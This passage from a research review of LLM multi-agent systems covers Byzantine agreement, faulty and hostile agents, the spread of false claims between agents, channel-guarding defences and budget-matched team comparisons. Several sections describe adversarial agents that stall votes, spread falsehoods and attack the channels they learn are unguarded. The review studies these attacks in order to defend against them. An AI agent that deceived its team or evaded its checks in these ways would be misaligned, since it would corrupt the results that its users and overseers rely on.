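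*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "monoculture collapse" for correlated failures among agents built on similar models. It also describes conformity bias, in which agents reinforce one another's errors instead of judging independently. Agents that discuss a question before voting may therefore lose some of the independence that makes a vote useful.

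In a star, if the orchestrator at the hub spoils the result 10% of the time, the team can't succeed more than 90% of the time, however good its workers are. If the workers are the three independent voters above, whose majority is right 89.6% of the time, the team succeeds 0.9 × 0.896 = 80.6% of the time, compared with 80% for one worker on its own.

### Agreement when some members may lie

Computer scientists call a fault Byzantine if the faulty member can do anything, including sending different messages to different recipients. Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved in 1980 that a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to reach agreement when f of them have such faults. A group therefore needs at least four members to tolerate one faulty member and at least seven to tolerate two.

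Three members are too few to tolerate even one faulty member. Suppose A sends "yes" to B and "no" to C, and B truthfully tells C that A said "yes". C would have received the same two messages if A had sent "no" to both and B had lied, so C can't tell which of them is faulty. A fourth member can supply the report that breaks the tie.

The bound rests on several assumptions:

- Every member can write to every other, and messages arrive within a known time.
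- A recipient knows who sent a message but can't prove to others what it said.
- Honest members follow the agreed procedure exactly.

The bound depends on the second assumption. If members sign their messages, or post them on a board that shows everyone the same text, a faulty member can no longer tell different members different things without being caught. If a trusted program counts the votes, 2f + 1 voters are enough, as long as all the honest ones give the right answer. The theorem is about agreement, not truth, so a group can meet its conditions and still agree on something false if all its honest members believe it.

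Language models often break the third assumption. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent in a full mesh a starting number between 0 and 50 and asked the group to settle on one of those numbers. No number was better than another. A run ended when two-thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds without agreement.

Even with no hostile agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. The rate was 67.4% for Qwen3-14B and 15.8% for Qwen3-8B. Across both models, it fell from 46.6% in groups of 4 to 33.3% in groups of 16. Warning the agents that some members might be hostile, when none were, lowered Qwen3-14B's rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

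Unlike the agents in AgentsNet, these agents had starting values, which may be one reason they found it harder to agree. When no members were hostile, a simple program would have solved the problem, for example by having every agent adopt the lowest number proposed in the first round.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four hostile agents to eight honest ones running Qwen3-14B. Even one hostile agent greatly reduced the rate of agreement. The hostile agents mostly stalled the groups until time ran out, and the groups rarely settled on an invalid number. The stopping rule contributed to the stalls because it required two-thirds of the votes. With four hostile agents among twelve, that is eight votes, so stopping could require the vote of every honest agent.

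The hostile agents could not send different messages to different recipients, so the problem was easier than the classical one. But the test used small models and only one hostile strategy, so it is better evidence for having a program count the votes than for any particular limit on what current models can do.

### An early experiment with faulty agents

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025; first appeared in 2024) compared six existing systems, two for each of three structures. Each system had one faulty agent, and the other agents had no information that it was faulty.

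| Structure in the paper | System | Agents | Faulty agent | Agent giving the final answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | MetaGPT | 5 | Code engineer | Test engineer |
| Linear | Self-collaboration | 3 | Coder | Tester |
| Flat | Camel | 2 | Assistant | User |
| Flat | SPP | 2–5 | Programmer | AI assistant |
| Hierarchical | MAD | 3 | Debater | Judge |
| Hierarchical | AgentVerse | 4 | Solver | Critic |

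The four tasks were writing short programs, solving trick arithmetic problems, translating ambiguous sentences and judging which of two chatbot answers was better. The researchers either changed an agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or added mistakes to its messages after it wrote them. They ran the systems on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

On average, performance dropped by 5.5% in the hierarchical systems, 10.5% in the flat ones and 23.7% in the linear ones. The order was the same for both models and both kinds of fault. The exact sizes are less certain, because the paper's conclusion gives hierarchical drops of 12.1% and 9.2% for the two kinds of fault, which cannot average 5.5%.

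Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchical systems' resilience to a higher-level agent that sees several versions of an answer. In MAD, the judge receives answers from two debaters, so it still has a good answer when one debater is faulty. In Self-collaboration, however, only one agent writes code. The resilience may therefore come more from having a second agent do the same work than from the hierarchy.

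Other differences between the systems make the comparison hard to interpret. Their prompts and team sizes differ, and one faulty agent is half of Camel's team. Self-collaboration and SPP did only the programming task, where faults caused the largest drop (22.6%, against 4.7% for translation). For the other three tasks, the linear result comes from MetaGPT alone and the flat result from Camel alone. The models are old, and no team had more than five agents.

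In the main experiment, the faulty agent was never the one that gave the final answer. A small side test on programming compared a fault in the agent that hands out the work with a fault in the agent that does it. Scores were four to five points lower when the task-giver was faulty. Camel scored 25.3 with a faulty user and 29.3 with a faulty assistant, and MetaGPT scored 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty coder. The tests did not include a faulty judge in MAD or a faulty critic in AgentVerse, so the results can't show how a hierarchy copes with a bad leader.

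Obvious errors sometimes helped. In one case, an agent noticed an introduced error and asked for a correction, and the revision also fixed an existing mistake in the code. Subtle errors were more harmful because they gave the agents no reason to check again.

The researchers also tested two remedies together: telling every agent to challenge what it receives, and adding an inspector that reads and corrects all messages. On programming tasks, Self-collaboration scored 76.2 with no faulty agents, 43.3 with a faulty coder, and 75.0 with the same coder and both remedies, which recovered 96.4% of the loss. But an inspector that intercepts every message is a kind of hub, because it has as much to read as a hub does and can do as much damage to the result.

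### When the fault is at the hub

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, varied the position of the fault. Their teams had seven agents, one running GPT-4o mini and six running the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. The table shows the share of agents that had the right answer after discussion, on ten questions of each kind. The safety questions test whether a model wrongly treats harmless requests as dangerous.

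| Structure | Mathematics | Safety questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Star, stronger model at the hub | 87.1% | 94.3% |
| Star, stronger model at the edge | 74.3% | 34.3% |
| Full mesh | 81.4% | 74.3% |
| Chain | 68.6% | 45.7% |

On the safety questions, the star was either the best structure or the worst, depending on which model was at the hub. A study that reported results for the star without identifying the hub model could have reached either conclusion.

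The six weaker agents that Zheng and colleagues call malicious were trying to answer correctly, and in the star with the stronger hub, 64% of all agents had the right mathematical answer before any discussion. Zheng and colleagues say that their teams often exceed the Byzantine bound, but that bound is for teams whose faulty members may lie in any way, so results from teams with weaker but honest agents don't contradict it.

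In another test, each of seven agents could adopt a more confident neighbour's answer. The researchers measured confidence from the model's internal activity. Only one agent was right at the start. After the exchange, all seven were right in a full mesh or in a star with the initially correct agent at the hub. Three were right in a chain, and two in a star with that agent at the edge. In all four cases, the total equals the initially correct agent plus its direct neighbours. A false answer held with high confidence would presumably spread in the same way.

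Zheng and colleagues also have a version in which agents state their own confidence. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) argues that this version assumes hostile agents report their confidence honestly. In its alternative, the recipient judges each message, and the communication graph limits how much influence a few bad agents can have.

A team can also replace its leader. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) describes one system with a fixed leader, whose proposals need a majority vote, and another that rotates the role. Rotation prevents one bad leader from blocking the team forever, but *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* notes that several bad leaders in a row force resource-intensive re-elections. If two of seven members are faulty and the team picks leaders at random without repeats, there is a 29% chance that the first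 leader is faulty and about a 5% chance that the first two both are. The other members also have to recognise a bad leader, which is difficult when its answers are plausible.

### Lost and damaged messages

A team can fail even when all of its agents work correctly, because messages may arrive late or incomplete, or not at all. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, introduced such faults into teams working on 100 tasks, including web administration, software repair and office work. They used three models and three structures:

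- **Sequential.** A planner, a worker, a verifier and a decision-maker form a chain.
- **Hierarchical.** A supervisor delegates to one worker, then checks its evidence and makes the decision.
- **Flat.** This is the same chain with a second route that carries the worker's evidence directly to the decision-maker.

The flat teams succeeded in 53.0% of runs with a fault, compared with 3.3% for sequential teams and 3.2% for hierarchical ones. Each hierarchical team had one supervisor and one worker, and the flat teams were not peer-to-peer meshes. The study therefore compares teams that have one route with teams that have two, and doesn't show that peers outperform a hierarchy.

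Five of the six faults in the main comparison affected the worker's evidence on its way to the decision, where only the flat team has a spare route. When a message carrying that evidence was lost, the spare route raised success by about 66 percentage points. When the fault came earlier, before the routes split, the difference was less than one point. The average difference therefore depends heavily on the mix of faults tested.

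The table shows what happened in the web administration tasks with DeepSeek V4 Flash when one message disappeared.

| Lost message | Sequential | Hierarchical | Flat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request for action | 90.7% | 94.6% | 87.0% |
| Result from a tool | 72.2% | 62.5% | 75.9% |
| Worker's evidence | 0% | 0% | 94.4% |

A team could often recover from losing a tool's result because the worker was still in a loop and could look for the data again. Of 110 such runs with the sequential and hierarchical teams, 82 received a later copy of the data, and 74 of those succeeded. All 28 that received no later copy failed. When evidence was lost on its way to the decision-maker, the loop had already ended and no agent looked for the data again.

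The scoring also makes the single-route teams look worse, because some tasks counted as successes only if the right evidence arrived along with the right answer. In one failed run, the final answer matched the expected one, but the verifier had accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence. Counting that run as a failure is reasonable for organisations that need an audit trail, but not all of them do.

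Damaged messages were harder to notice than lost ones. Among failures with complete records, 76.2% of those caused by partial messages were silent, meaning they gave no immediate sign of trouble, compared with none of those caused by a lost or late evidence message. The second route in flat teams barely reduced silent failures, which occurred in 17.6% of sequential runs and 16.6% of flat ones. Flat teams had far fewer visible failures, so silent ones made up about half of their total.

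Zhou and colleagues found that resending requests and discarding duplicates fixed lost and repeated messages, but incomplete or altered messages required checking the evidence and fetching it again. In one test, fetching fresh evidence rescued all 18 sequential runs when only the first message was corrupt, but none when the replacement was corrupt too. Sending another copy of bad evidence doesn't help either, so a spare route is useful only if it avoids the original fault.

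### How false content spreads

*NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) placed one agent that spread falsehoods in a team of six running GPT-4o mini. In each of ten rounds, every agent read its neighbours' answers and reconsidered its own. The table gives the accuracy of the five honest agents before any discussion and after ten rounds.

| Structure | Checking facts | Commonsense questions | Mathematics |
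| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain | 93.5% → 84.2% | 64.9% → 65.4% | 86.6% → 83.7% |
| Ring | 93.9% → 78.2% | 63.9% → 61.4% | 87.1% → 83.9% |
| Tree | 93.9% → 75.0% | 63.2% → 57.5% | 87.6% → 83.0% |
| Star | 95.0% → 66.8% | 64.1% → 53.5% | 86.7% → 84.8% |
| Full mesh | 94.1% → 80.4% | 63.6% → 58.3% | 87.1% → 85.8% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that highly connected teams are more vulnerable, but their results only partly support this. The chain kept the most accuracy on facts, which fits their conclusion because a falsehood takes several rounds to travel along it. But the full mesh, which has the most channels, did better on facts than the ring, the tree and the star, and it finished with the highest accuracy on mathematics.

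More channels bring a falsehood to everyone sooner, but they also bring honest answers to compare it with, and these two effects may work against each other. In the six-agent mesh, each honest agent reads one false message and four honest ones in every round, whereas a worker whose only neighbour is a hostile hub reads only false messages. The proportion of false messages an agent reads may therefore matter more than the number of channels.

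The type of content also affects how far it spreads. The agents accepted misinformation but tended to resist bias and harmful material, which the models' safety training probably helps them recognise. They resisted false mathematics better than false facts, perhaps because an agent can redo a calculation.

*Colosseum* (2026) varied the number of hostile agents in teams that schedule meetings. When several agents repeated the same false claim about one colleague, such as that the colleague was away all week, belief in the claim rose roughly in line with the number of agents repeating it. This held in most of the structures tested, which included a path, a star, a full mesh and random graphs. Overall schedule quality fell less. It fell more when each hostile agent targeted a different colleague, even though each claim spread less, so the spread of a false claim is a poor measure of the damage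 it does.

### Guarding the channels that matter most

Checking every message takes time and money, and a detector that raises false alarms also blocks good messages. In *MESA*, Li, Domico and colleagues (2026) present a method for choosing which channels to check first. To measure how much each channel mattered in eight kinds of graph, they replaced the messages on one channel at a time with false ones and recorded how often a correct result became wrong.

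An attack on a single channel in a simulated customer-service team succeeded about 35% of the time in a chain and 10% in a full mesh. This suggests that dense graphs are safer, but Yu and colleagues, who tested a hostile agent instead of a corrupt channel, concluded that they were more vulnerable. A hostile agent in a mesh can write to every other agent, so adding channels extends its reach. A corrupt channel in a five-agent mesh is one of twenty, and its recipient still hears from three other agents. In a five-agent chain, it is one of four and carries everything the next agent receives.

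The effect of a false message also depends on what the other agents already know. In customer service, one agent sees the customer's records and another sees the refund policy, so the supervisor can't tell from memory that a report is false. When all the agents instead debated the same question, false messages changed the result no more than about 7% of the time on average in any structure.

Within a single team, a few channels accounted for much of the risk. In customer service, the most damaging 20% of channels accounted for 59% of successful attacks. MESA is meant to predict which channels these are without any record of attacks. It ranks every channel on eight features and averages the ranks with equal weight.

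Six of the features describe the channel's place in the graph, such as whether it lies on many shortest routes and whether there is another route around it. The other two are the drops in accuracy when the researchers remove the channel or blank out its messages in healthy runs. The graph features alone were only slightly better than chance, and most of the benefit came from the healthy runs. This suggests that a diagram of a team is a poor guide to which channels the team relies on.

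| Customer service | Random choice | Graph features only | MESA | Perfect hindsight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Successful attacks covered by 10% of channels | 15.5% | 16.9% | 33.9% | 39.6% |

Random choice covers more than 10% because these graphs are small. A chain of five agents has only four channels, so a 10% budget rounds up to one channel, or 25% of the total.

A defence that covers an attack may not stop it. Li and colleagues added a detector that checks each message against the recipient's other evidence and blocks unsupported claims.

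| Channels checked | Attacks prevented | Accuracy with no attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20%, chosen at random | 14.0% | 97.4% |
| 20%, chosen by MESA | 32.2% | 93.3% |
| All | 34.0% | 90.9% |

Checking only the fifth of channels that MESA ranked highest gave almost the same benefit as checking all of them. But the detector missed about two-thirds of attacks even when it checked every channel, so a better detector would help more than a better ranking. Checking the channels MESA chose also blocked more useful messages than checking randomly chosen ones, presumably because important channels also carry important messages in normal operation.

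If the same channels are always guarded, attackers can work out which ones they are. In chains, rings and stars with two guarded channels, attackers who knew only the ranking of channels succeeded 9.2% of the time, while those who also knew which two were guarded succeeded 58.3% of the time. Choosing the two at random from the four highest-ranked channels lowered the second figure to 47.8% but raised the first to 12.8%. In deployment, attackers may be unable to reach the most damaging channels. Attacks on internal channels succeeded most often, up to about 70% of the time in a ring, compared with 5–18% for channels that carry text from users or from records that users can edit.

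Li and colleagues' customer-service test used 20 tasks they wrote themselves, and the teams had at most seven agents. MESA also needs a fixed workflow, because a channel that exists for only one run provides no history to learn from. When Li and colleagues rebuilt the workflow in LangGraph, MESA's scores still tracked the measured risk closely, with rank correlations of 0.71 and 0.86 for the two models tested.

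### Using structure to diagnose failures

After a failure, someone has to work out what went wrong from a long log of messages. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether knowing the team's structure makes this easier. One of its logs comes from a team building a file-transfer tool. A reviewer asked for tests of interrupted transfers. The tester instead added tests for an unrelated function that squares numbers, and these passed the next review. The last two messages make sense on their own, so a reader can spot the mistake only by knowing that the tester could see the original request.

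The researchers found that structures tended to fail in different ways:

- **Pipelines** lost information between stages, or later agents ignored it.
- **Centralised teams** had faulty or missing checks of the final result.
- **Shared message pools** drifted from the specification as later readers reinterpreted earlier posts.
- **Decentralised teams** confused their roles or waited for one another.

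Their diagnostic system, MAScope, first uses a language model to work out the structure from the log. A second model then reads the log with the structure, a description of its typical problems and how often each of 14 failure types occurred in earlier teams of that kind. The score below is macro-F1, which balances missed failures against false alarms for each type and averages the results. A perfect score is 1. For this comparison, the researchers supplied the true structure.

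| Diagnosing model | Log only | Log and structure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-mini | 0.173 | 0.350 |
| gpt-5.4 | 0.372 | 0.399 |

The smaller model still scored 0.346 with the structure that MAScope inferred for itself. The researchers estimate that diagnosing 1,000 logs this way costs about 6% as much as using the larger model, if the structure stays the same and the system infers it only once.

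The main set of 851 logs came from three frameworks, each with only one structure. ChatDev supplied all the pipelines, Magentic all the centralised teams and MetaGPT all the shared pools. The statistical link between structure and failure could therefore reflect differences in prompts or tasks between the frameworks. The structure labels are also disputable, since Huang and colleagues treated MetaGPT as linear.

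Liu and colleagues also built 408 logs in a single framework, covering all four structures, to test whether MAScope could recognise a structure without clues from the framework. Its accuracy was 76.5%, compared with 93.8% on the main set. In a third set, where the researchers introduced known faults into teams with several structures, knowing the structure raised the smaller model's score only from 0.304 to 0.321, about a tenth of its gain on the main set. The larger model's score rose from 0.320 to 0.356.

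## Does any structure win when every team has the same budget?

A team may outperform a single agent because it is well organised, or only because it uses more computation. To separate the two effects, researchers try to give every structure the same budget. No structure has won on every task in these comparisons, and in several a single agent matched or beat a team. Equal budgets are hard to arrange, however, and in the largest of these studies the teams probably had a larger computation budget than the single agents.

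### Results on six kinds of task

Kim and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each working alone and in four kinds of team: independent, centralised, peer-to-peer (a full mesh) and hybrid. Every structure had the same prompts and tools, and teams had three workers. There were six benchmarks:

- **Finance-Agent** has questions for an entry-level financial analyst.
- **BrowseComp-Plus** requires information from several websites.
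- **PlanCraft** requires an agent to craft an item in Minecraft.
- **WorkBench** has office tasks, such as managing email and calendars, with 16 tools.
- **SWE-bench Verified** has reported problems to fix in real software.
- **Terminal-Bench** has jobs to do at a computer's command line.

They ran nine models on the first four benchmarks and report eight on the last two, because Anthropic had retired Claude Sonnet 3.7. With five structures, that makes 260 configurations. The table gives the single agents' average success rate and each team's relative change from it. The peer-to-peer and hybrid figures for the command line are averages of individual models' scores.

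| Task | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Peer-to-peer | Hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finance | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% | +73.1% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% | Small gain |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% | −39.1% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% | −2.1% |
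| Command line | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% | −6% | −15% |

The average change across all teams and tasks was −0.3%. Without finance, the average for the other five tasks is about −15% if every entry in the table counts equally.

Relative changes also make gains look larger than losses. Centralised teams gained 28 percentage points on finance, from 34.9% to 63.1%, and lost 29 points on planning, from 56.8% to 28.2%. The paper reports these as +80.8% and −50.3%.

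The smaller differences are uncertain. There were only 20 software repair tasks and 20 command-line tasks, so any one configuration's score on either set could be off by about 20 points in either direction.

### Why finance and planning differ

Kim and colleagues explain the contrast with examples from the logs. A single agent needed three turns to make a diorite wall in Minecraft. It looked up the recipe (six blocks of diorite in a two-by-three pattern), moved the blocks into the crafting grid and crafted the wall. The centralised team split this job among three agents, one of which did the redundant inventory check. The recipe lookup was instantaneous, so giving it to a separate agent saved no time, and the team had to exchange messages about a job that wasn't worth dividing.

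In the finance example, a single agent searched for news of a merger, then searched company filings, and then used five more turns on other searches, but still did not cover enough of the topic. The centralised team gave news and regulation to one worker, filings to another and the effects on operations to a third. None of the three needed another's results to begin, and an orchestrator combined their findings.

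Both examples fit the view that teams help when a task divides into independent parts. But the independent teams, whose agents never communicated, also improved on finance by 57%, or about 20 points, which is roughly 70% of the centralised teams' gain. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having three agents search instead of one. Joining their answers may also have helped, because the benchmark grades against a rubric and a longer answer can cover more of its points.

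### The cost of each structure

The next table gives averages for each structure, with overhead counted in turns.

| | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Peer-to-peer | Hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success rate | 46.6% | 37.0% | 46.3% | 47.7% | 45.2% |
| Turns | 7.2 | 11.4 | 27.7 | 26.1 | 44.3 |
| Overhead | 0% | 58% | 285% | 263% | 515% |

Peer-to-peer teams had the highest success rate, but they were only about one point ahead of single agents and took 3.6 times as many turns. Hybrid teams took more than six times as many turns and did slightly worse.

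Kim and colleagues label these as averages over six benchmarks, but the success rates for single agents and centralised teams match the averages over the first four, so they probably come from an earlier version of the study. Over all six, single agents average 45.5% and centralised teams 43.9%.

The researchers also fitted a power law to the number of turns T:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

Here n is the number of agents. The formula predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. Kim and colleagues conclude from this that once a team has more than three or four members, each agent has too little of a fixed budget left for reasoning.

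The formula is weak evidence for that limit because it was fitted to the averages for each structure, and the teams in the main experiment were all about the same size. For three agents it gives 24 turns, but independent teams of three took 11.4 and peer-to-peer teams of three took 26.1. The curve therefore mixes the effect of adding agents with the effect of letting them communicate. In a separate test that varied team size from one to nine, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, well above the supposed limit, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's peer-to-peer teams peaked at a smaller size.

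### Whether the budgets were equal

Kim and colleagues report matching all the systems on reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per trial, and on maximum steps, but the step limits in their appendix differ. A single agent could take at most 10 steps. A centralised team had three workers, each taking up to three steps per round for up to five rounds, which allows 45 steps without counting the orchestrator's. A peer-to-peer team could take 27.

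The reported token efficiency also suggests that the systems did not use equal numbers of tokens. If they had, success per token would differ only as much as the success rates do, and hybrid teams would be about 3% less efficient than single agents. By the paper's figures, single agents were five times as efficient, which implies that hybrid teams used nearly five times as many tokens.

If the teams did have larger budgets, their losses on planning are even more striking, but their gains on finance are less so because nobody tested a single agent with 45 steps instead of 10.

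The budget was also small. The 4,800 tokens in each trial allow only a few thousand words of reasoning, far less than agents use on the long programming jobs that Mao and colleagues timed. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Error amplification

The study's most quoted figures are its error amplification estimates of 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for peer-to-peer, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralised. In a January 2026 Google blog post, Kim and colleagues describe error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. In the paper, they instead define these log-based figures as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause.

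The success rates show how often teams actually fail. A single agent fails 53.4% of the time, so the ratios are:

- **Independent:** 0.630 / 0.534 = 1.18
- **Centralised:** 0.537 / 0.534 = 1.01
- **Peer-to-peer:** 0.523 / 0.534 = 0.98
- **Hybrid:** 0.548 / 0.534 = 1.03

Centralised teams failed about as often as single agents, and independent teams failed about 18% more often than single agents. The independent teams might have done better with a vote, because their aggregator only joined the answers together, which left every mistake in the result.

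There is some evidence that orchestrators catch errors. In 8.3% of cases, agents in centralised teams left out facts they had already established, compared with 15.8–25.2% for single agents. Agents in centralised teams also contradicted themselves less. These improvements did not raise the overall success rate, perhaps because coordination used steps that a single agent would have spent on the task. Hybrid teams had the most coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, at 12.4% compared with 1.8% for centralised teams.

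### The threshold near 45%

The study's main practical advice is that more agents are unlikely to help if a single agent already succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This threshold comes from a regression, an equation fitted to the results of all 260 configurations. Two of its terms matter here:

0.040 × log(1 + n) − 0.236 × P × log(1 + n)

P is the single agent's success rate on the task, measured, like every quantity in the equation, in standard deviations from its average. Adding agents raises the predicted score only while 0.236 × P is less than 0.040, which means P must be below 0.17. Kim and colleagues convert this threshold to a success rate of about 45%.

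The threshold is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so it could be zero. If the second coefficient is held fixed, the threshold could lie from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it.

The second coefficient, which makes agents less useful as P rises, is also uncertain. Its p-value is 0.004 if the 260 results are independent, but they are not, because results on the same benchmark share tasks and tools. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this by clustering the results by benchmark, the p-value rose to 0.105, above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

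The effect of P on its own remained significant after clustering, also with a p-value of 0.004. This shows only that teams do better on tasks that single agents also find easy, but Kim and colleagues cite the p-value as confirmation of the threshold. One other effect, which links error amplification to the single agent's success rate, also remained significant (p = 0.030).

The researchers tested the 45% rule on eight models, using software repair and command-line tasks. It correctly predicted whether a team would beat a single agent in 15 of 16 cases. The exception was GPT-5 on software repair, where it scored 65% alone and 70% in its best team.

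This check compared the single agent with whichever of four teams scored best. With only 20 tasks, one of the four will often come out ahead by luck. The best team won in all nine cases where the single agent scored below 45%. Someone who followed the rule and picked the centralised team would have won only five of those cases, tied two and lost two.

The journal version of the study, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), more cautiously describes the threshold as "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

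Another difficulty is that chance variation in the single agent's score can create a misleading relationship between that score and the team's gain, as Yang and Shi (2026) point out in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* Suppose that teams and single agents both have a true success rate of 45%. A team that scores 45% appears to gain ten points if the single agent happens to score 35%, and to lose ten if it happens to score 55%. Plotting the team's gain against the single agent's score would then give a line that slopes downward and crosses zero at 45%, even though the structure made no difference.

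Yang and Shi show that the slope in such a plot tends towards λβ − (1 − λ), where β is the true slope and λ is the share of the variation in single-agent scores that reflects real differences rather than luck. If there is no true effect (β = 0) and λ is 0.8, the slope still tends towards −0.2. Luck matters a lot in a test of 20 tasks, where a true success rate of 45% has a standard error of 11 points. The regression may have the same problem, because it uses single-agent scores both as results and as a predictor.

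### Predicting the best structure

Kim and colleagues also report that their equation picked the best structure for 87% of the configurations they held out from fitting. Random choice would be right 20% of the time, and a model based only on capability was right 54% of the time. The held-out configurations came from the same six benchmarks as the rest, so the 87% figure doesn't show how well the equation would work on a new kind of task. When the researchers held out a whole benchmark, the equation predicted success rates poorly.

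The equation was also tested on three newer models in web browsing. Its predictions were the same for each, because all three have the same score on the capability index it uses.

| Success rate | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Peer-to-peer | Hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted for all three | 52% | 41% | 48% | 50% | 56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 35% | 48% | 48% | 39% |
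| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% | 40% | 44% | 50% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 36% | 48% | 40% | 40% |

The equation always predicted that the hybrid team would do best, which was never correct. Its predictions for centralised teams were more accurate, with an average error of 3%. Newer models can still benefit from teams. Gemini 3 Pro's success rate rose from 36% alone to 50% in a peer-to-peer team, although both Gemini models were below the 45% threshold when working alone.

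The coordination measurements add little to the equation's predictive power. The equation explained 36.0% of the variation in held-out results using only the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents, and adding all the other terms raised this to 37.3%. One reason is that the researchers used a single value of each coordination measure for each structure. For example, they gave every hybrid team an overhead of 515%, whatever its task. The equation therefore can't show whether teams that talked more on a given task did worse.

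This design also makes it hard to separate the effects of the measures. Five structures allow at most four independent comparisons, but the equation includes six quantities that depend on structure: the number of agents, overhead, message density, redundancy, efficiency and error amplification. If all six were constant within each structure, no data from these five structures could separate the effects of the six quantities.

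Some of the study's figures have changed since its first version. In the January blog post, Kim and colleagues describe 180 configurations on four benchmarks, an equation that explained 51.3% of the variation, and correct choices for 87% of "unseen tasks". The current version adds two benchmarks, and its equation explains 37.3% of the variation, or 41.3% with a capability measure based on the agents' own results. An apparent penalty for high overhead on tasks with many tools was highly significant with four benchmarks, but much smaller and no longer significant with six.

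### Mixing strong and weak models

A team with a limited budget might use an expensive model for some roles and a cheap one for others. Kim and colleagues tried 13 such mixtures in web browsing. Centralised mixtures scored on average 12.6 points below centralised teams that used only the stronger model, while peer-to-peer mixtures scored 2 points above peer-to-peer teams that used only the stronger model.

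In centralised teams, giving the stronger model to the workers was slightly better than giving it to the orchestrator.

| Models | Strong orchestrator, weak workers | Weak orchestrator, strong workers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano | 19% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.7 | 37% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash | 18% | 23% |

The differences are only two to five points on at most 100 tasks, so they could be due to chance. The budgets were also unequal, because a team with three strong workers uses the expensive model more than one with a single strong orchestrator. Still, the results don't support the common practice of saving the best model for the orchestrator. Zheng and colleagues, however, found that putting the stronger model at the hub helped a great deal in a star whose members discussed one question. The tasks may explain the difference, because in web browsing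 even a good orchestrator can only combine information that the workers have found.

### A test of the 45% rule in customer service

Yang and Shi tested the rule on customer service under a written policy, a kind of work that Kim and colleagues had not covered. They used τ²-bench, a set of simulated conversations with customers of an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Another model played the customer and revealed information gradually. Telecom customers could also operate their own devices.

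In a preregistered study, the researchers compared a single agent with a centralised team of three agents running the same model: an orchestrator that talked to the customer, a database agent that used the tools, and an adviser on company policy. Each system attempted 50 tasks three times for each combination of model and company.

Yang and Shi limited the tokens the agents wrote, not the ones they read. In a pilot, the single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote, so a limit on the total would mostly have penalised the team for repeating its instructions in several contexts. For each combination, they first ran the single agent without a limit, found the token count that three-quarters of its runs stayed within, and allowed the team four times that amount. No calibration run needed more than 3.85 times that count, so the limit would not have restricted any of them.

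The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations that passed the researchers' basic technical checks, and tied in the other. The average loss in the main analysis was 28 points. The largest loss was with Gemini 3 Flash on telecom tasks, where success fell from 91.3% for the single agent to 10.7% for the team.

Most single agents scored above 45%, where the rule correctly predicted that the team would lose. Only two combinations were clearly below that threshold, and the team lost in both, by 13 and 22 points. This is direct evidence against using the rule for this type of work, though from only two cases.

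Teams often ran out of tokens before finishing the conversation, and those runs account for 74% of the average loss. Because the customer reveals information one turn at a time, the orchestrator can't divide the whole job in advance as it could with the merger question. It has to replan after each message or database report, which uses tokens each time.

The division of labour also did not prevent the errors it was meant to prevent. Single agents made a database change that the task did not call for in 55 of 1,950 runs, and teams did so in 43, too small a difference to rule out chance. Teams failed more often because nobody made a necessary change, in 268 runs compared with 126 for single agents.

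The team was also seriously handicapped because its orchestrator could not see the descriptions of the tools, so it often gave orders that the database agent could not follow. Only 25% of its orders to change the database went through exactly as written. Another 13% named a tool that did not exist, 19% used the wrong names for the tool's inputs, and the database agent refused or redirected 41%. Yang and Shi had planned to fix any such problem and repeat the experiment. Their fix raised the share of orders that went through as written to 72% in a small trial, but they did not repeat the main runs. A better-designed team might therefore lose by less.

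Changing the model that played the customer also changed the result for GPT-5 nano's team on airline tasks, from a tie to a ten-point gain, the only clear gain in the study. Yang and Shi could not determine whether teams lose more as models become more capable. They estimated a loss of 0.41 points for each extra point of capability, but the 95% interval runs from a loss of 1.51 to a gain of 0.68.

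### One agent with a team's budget

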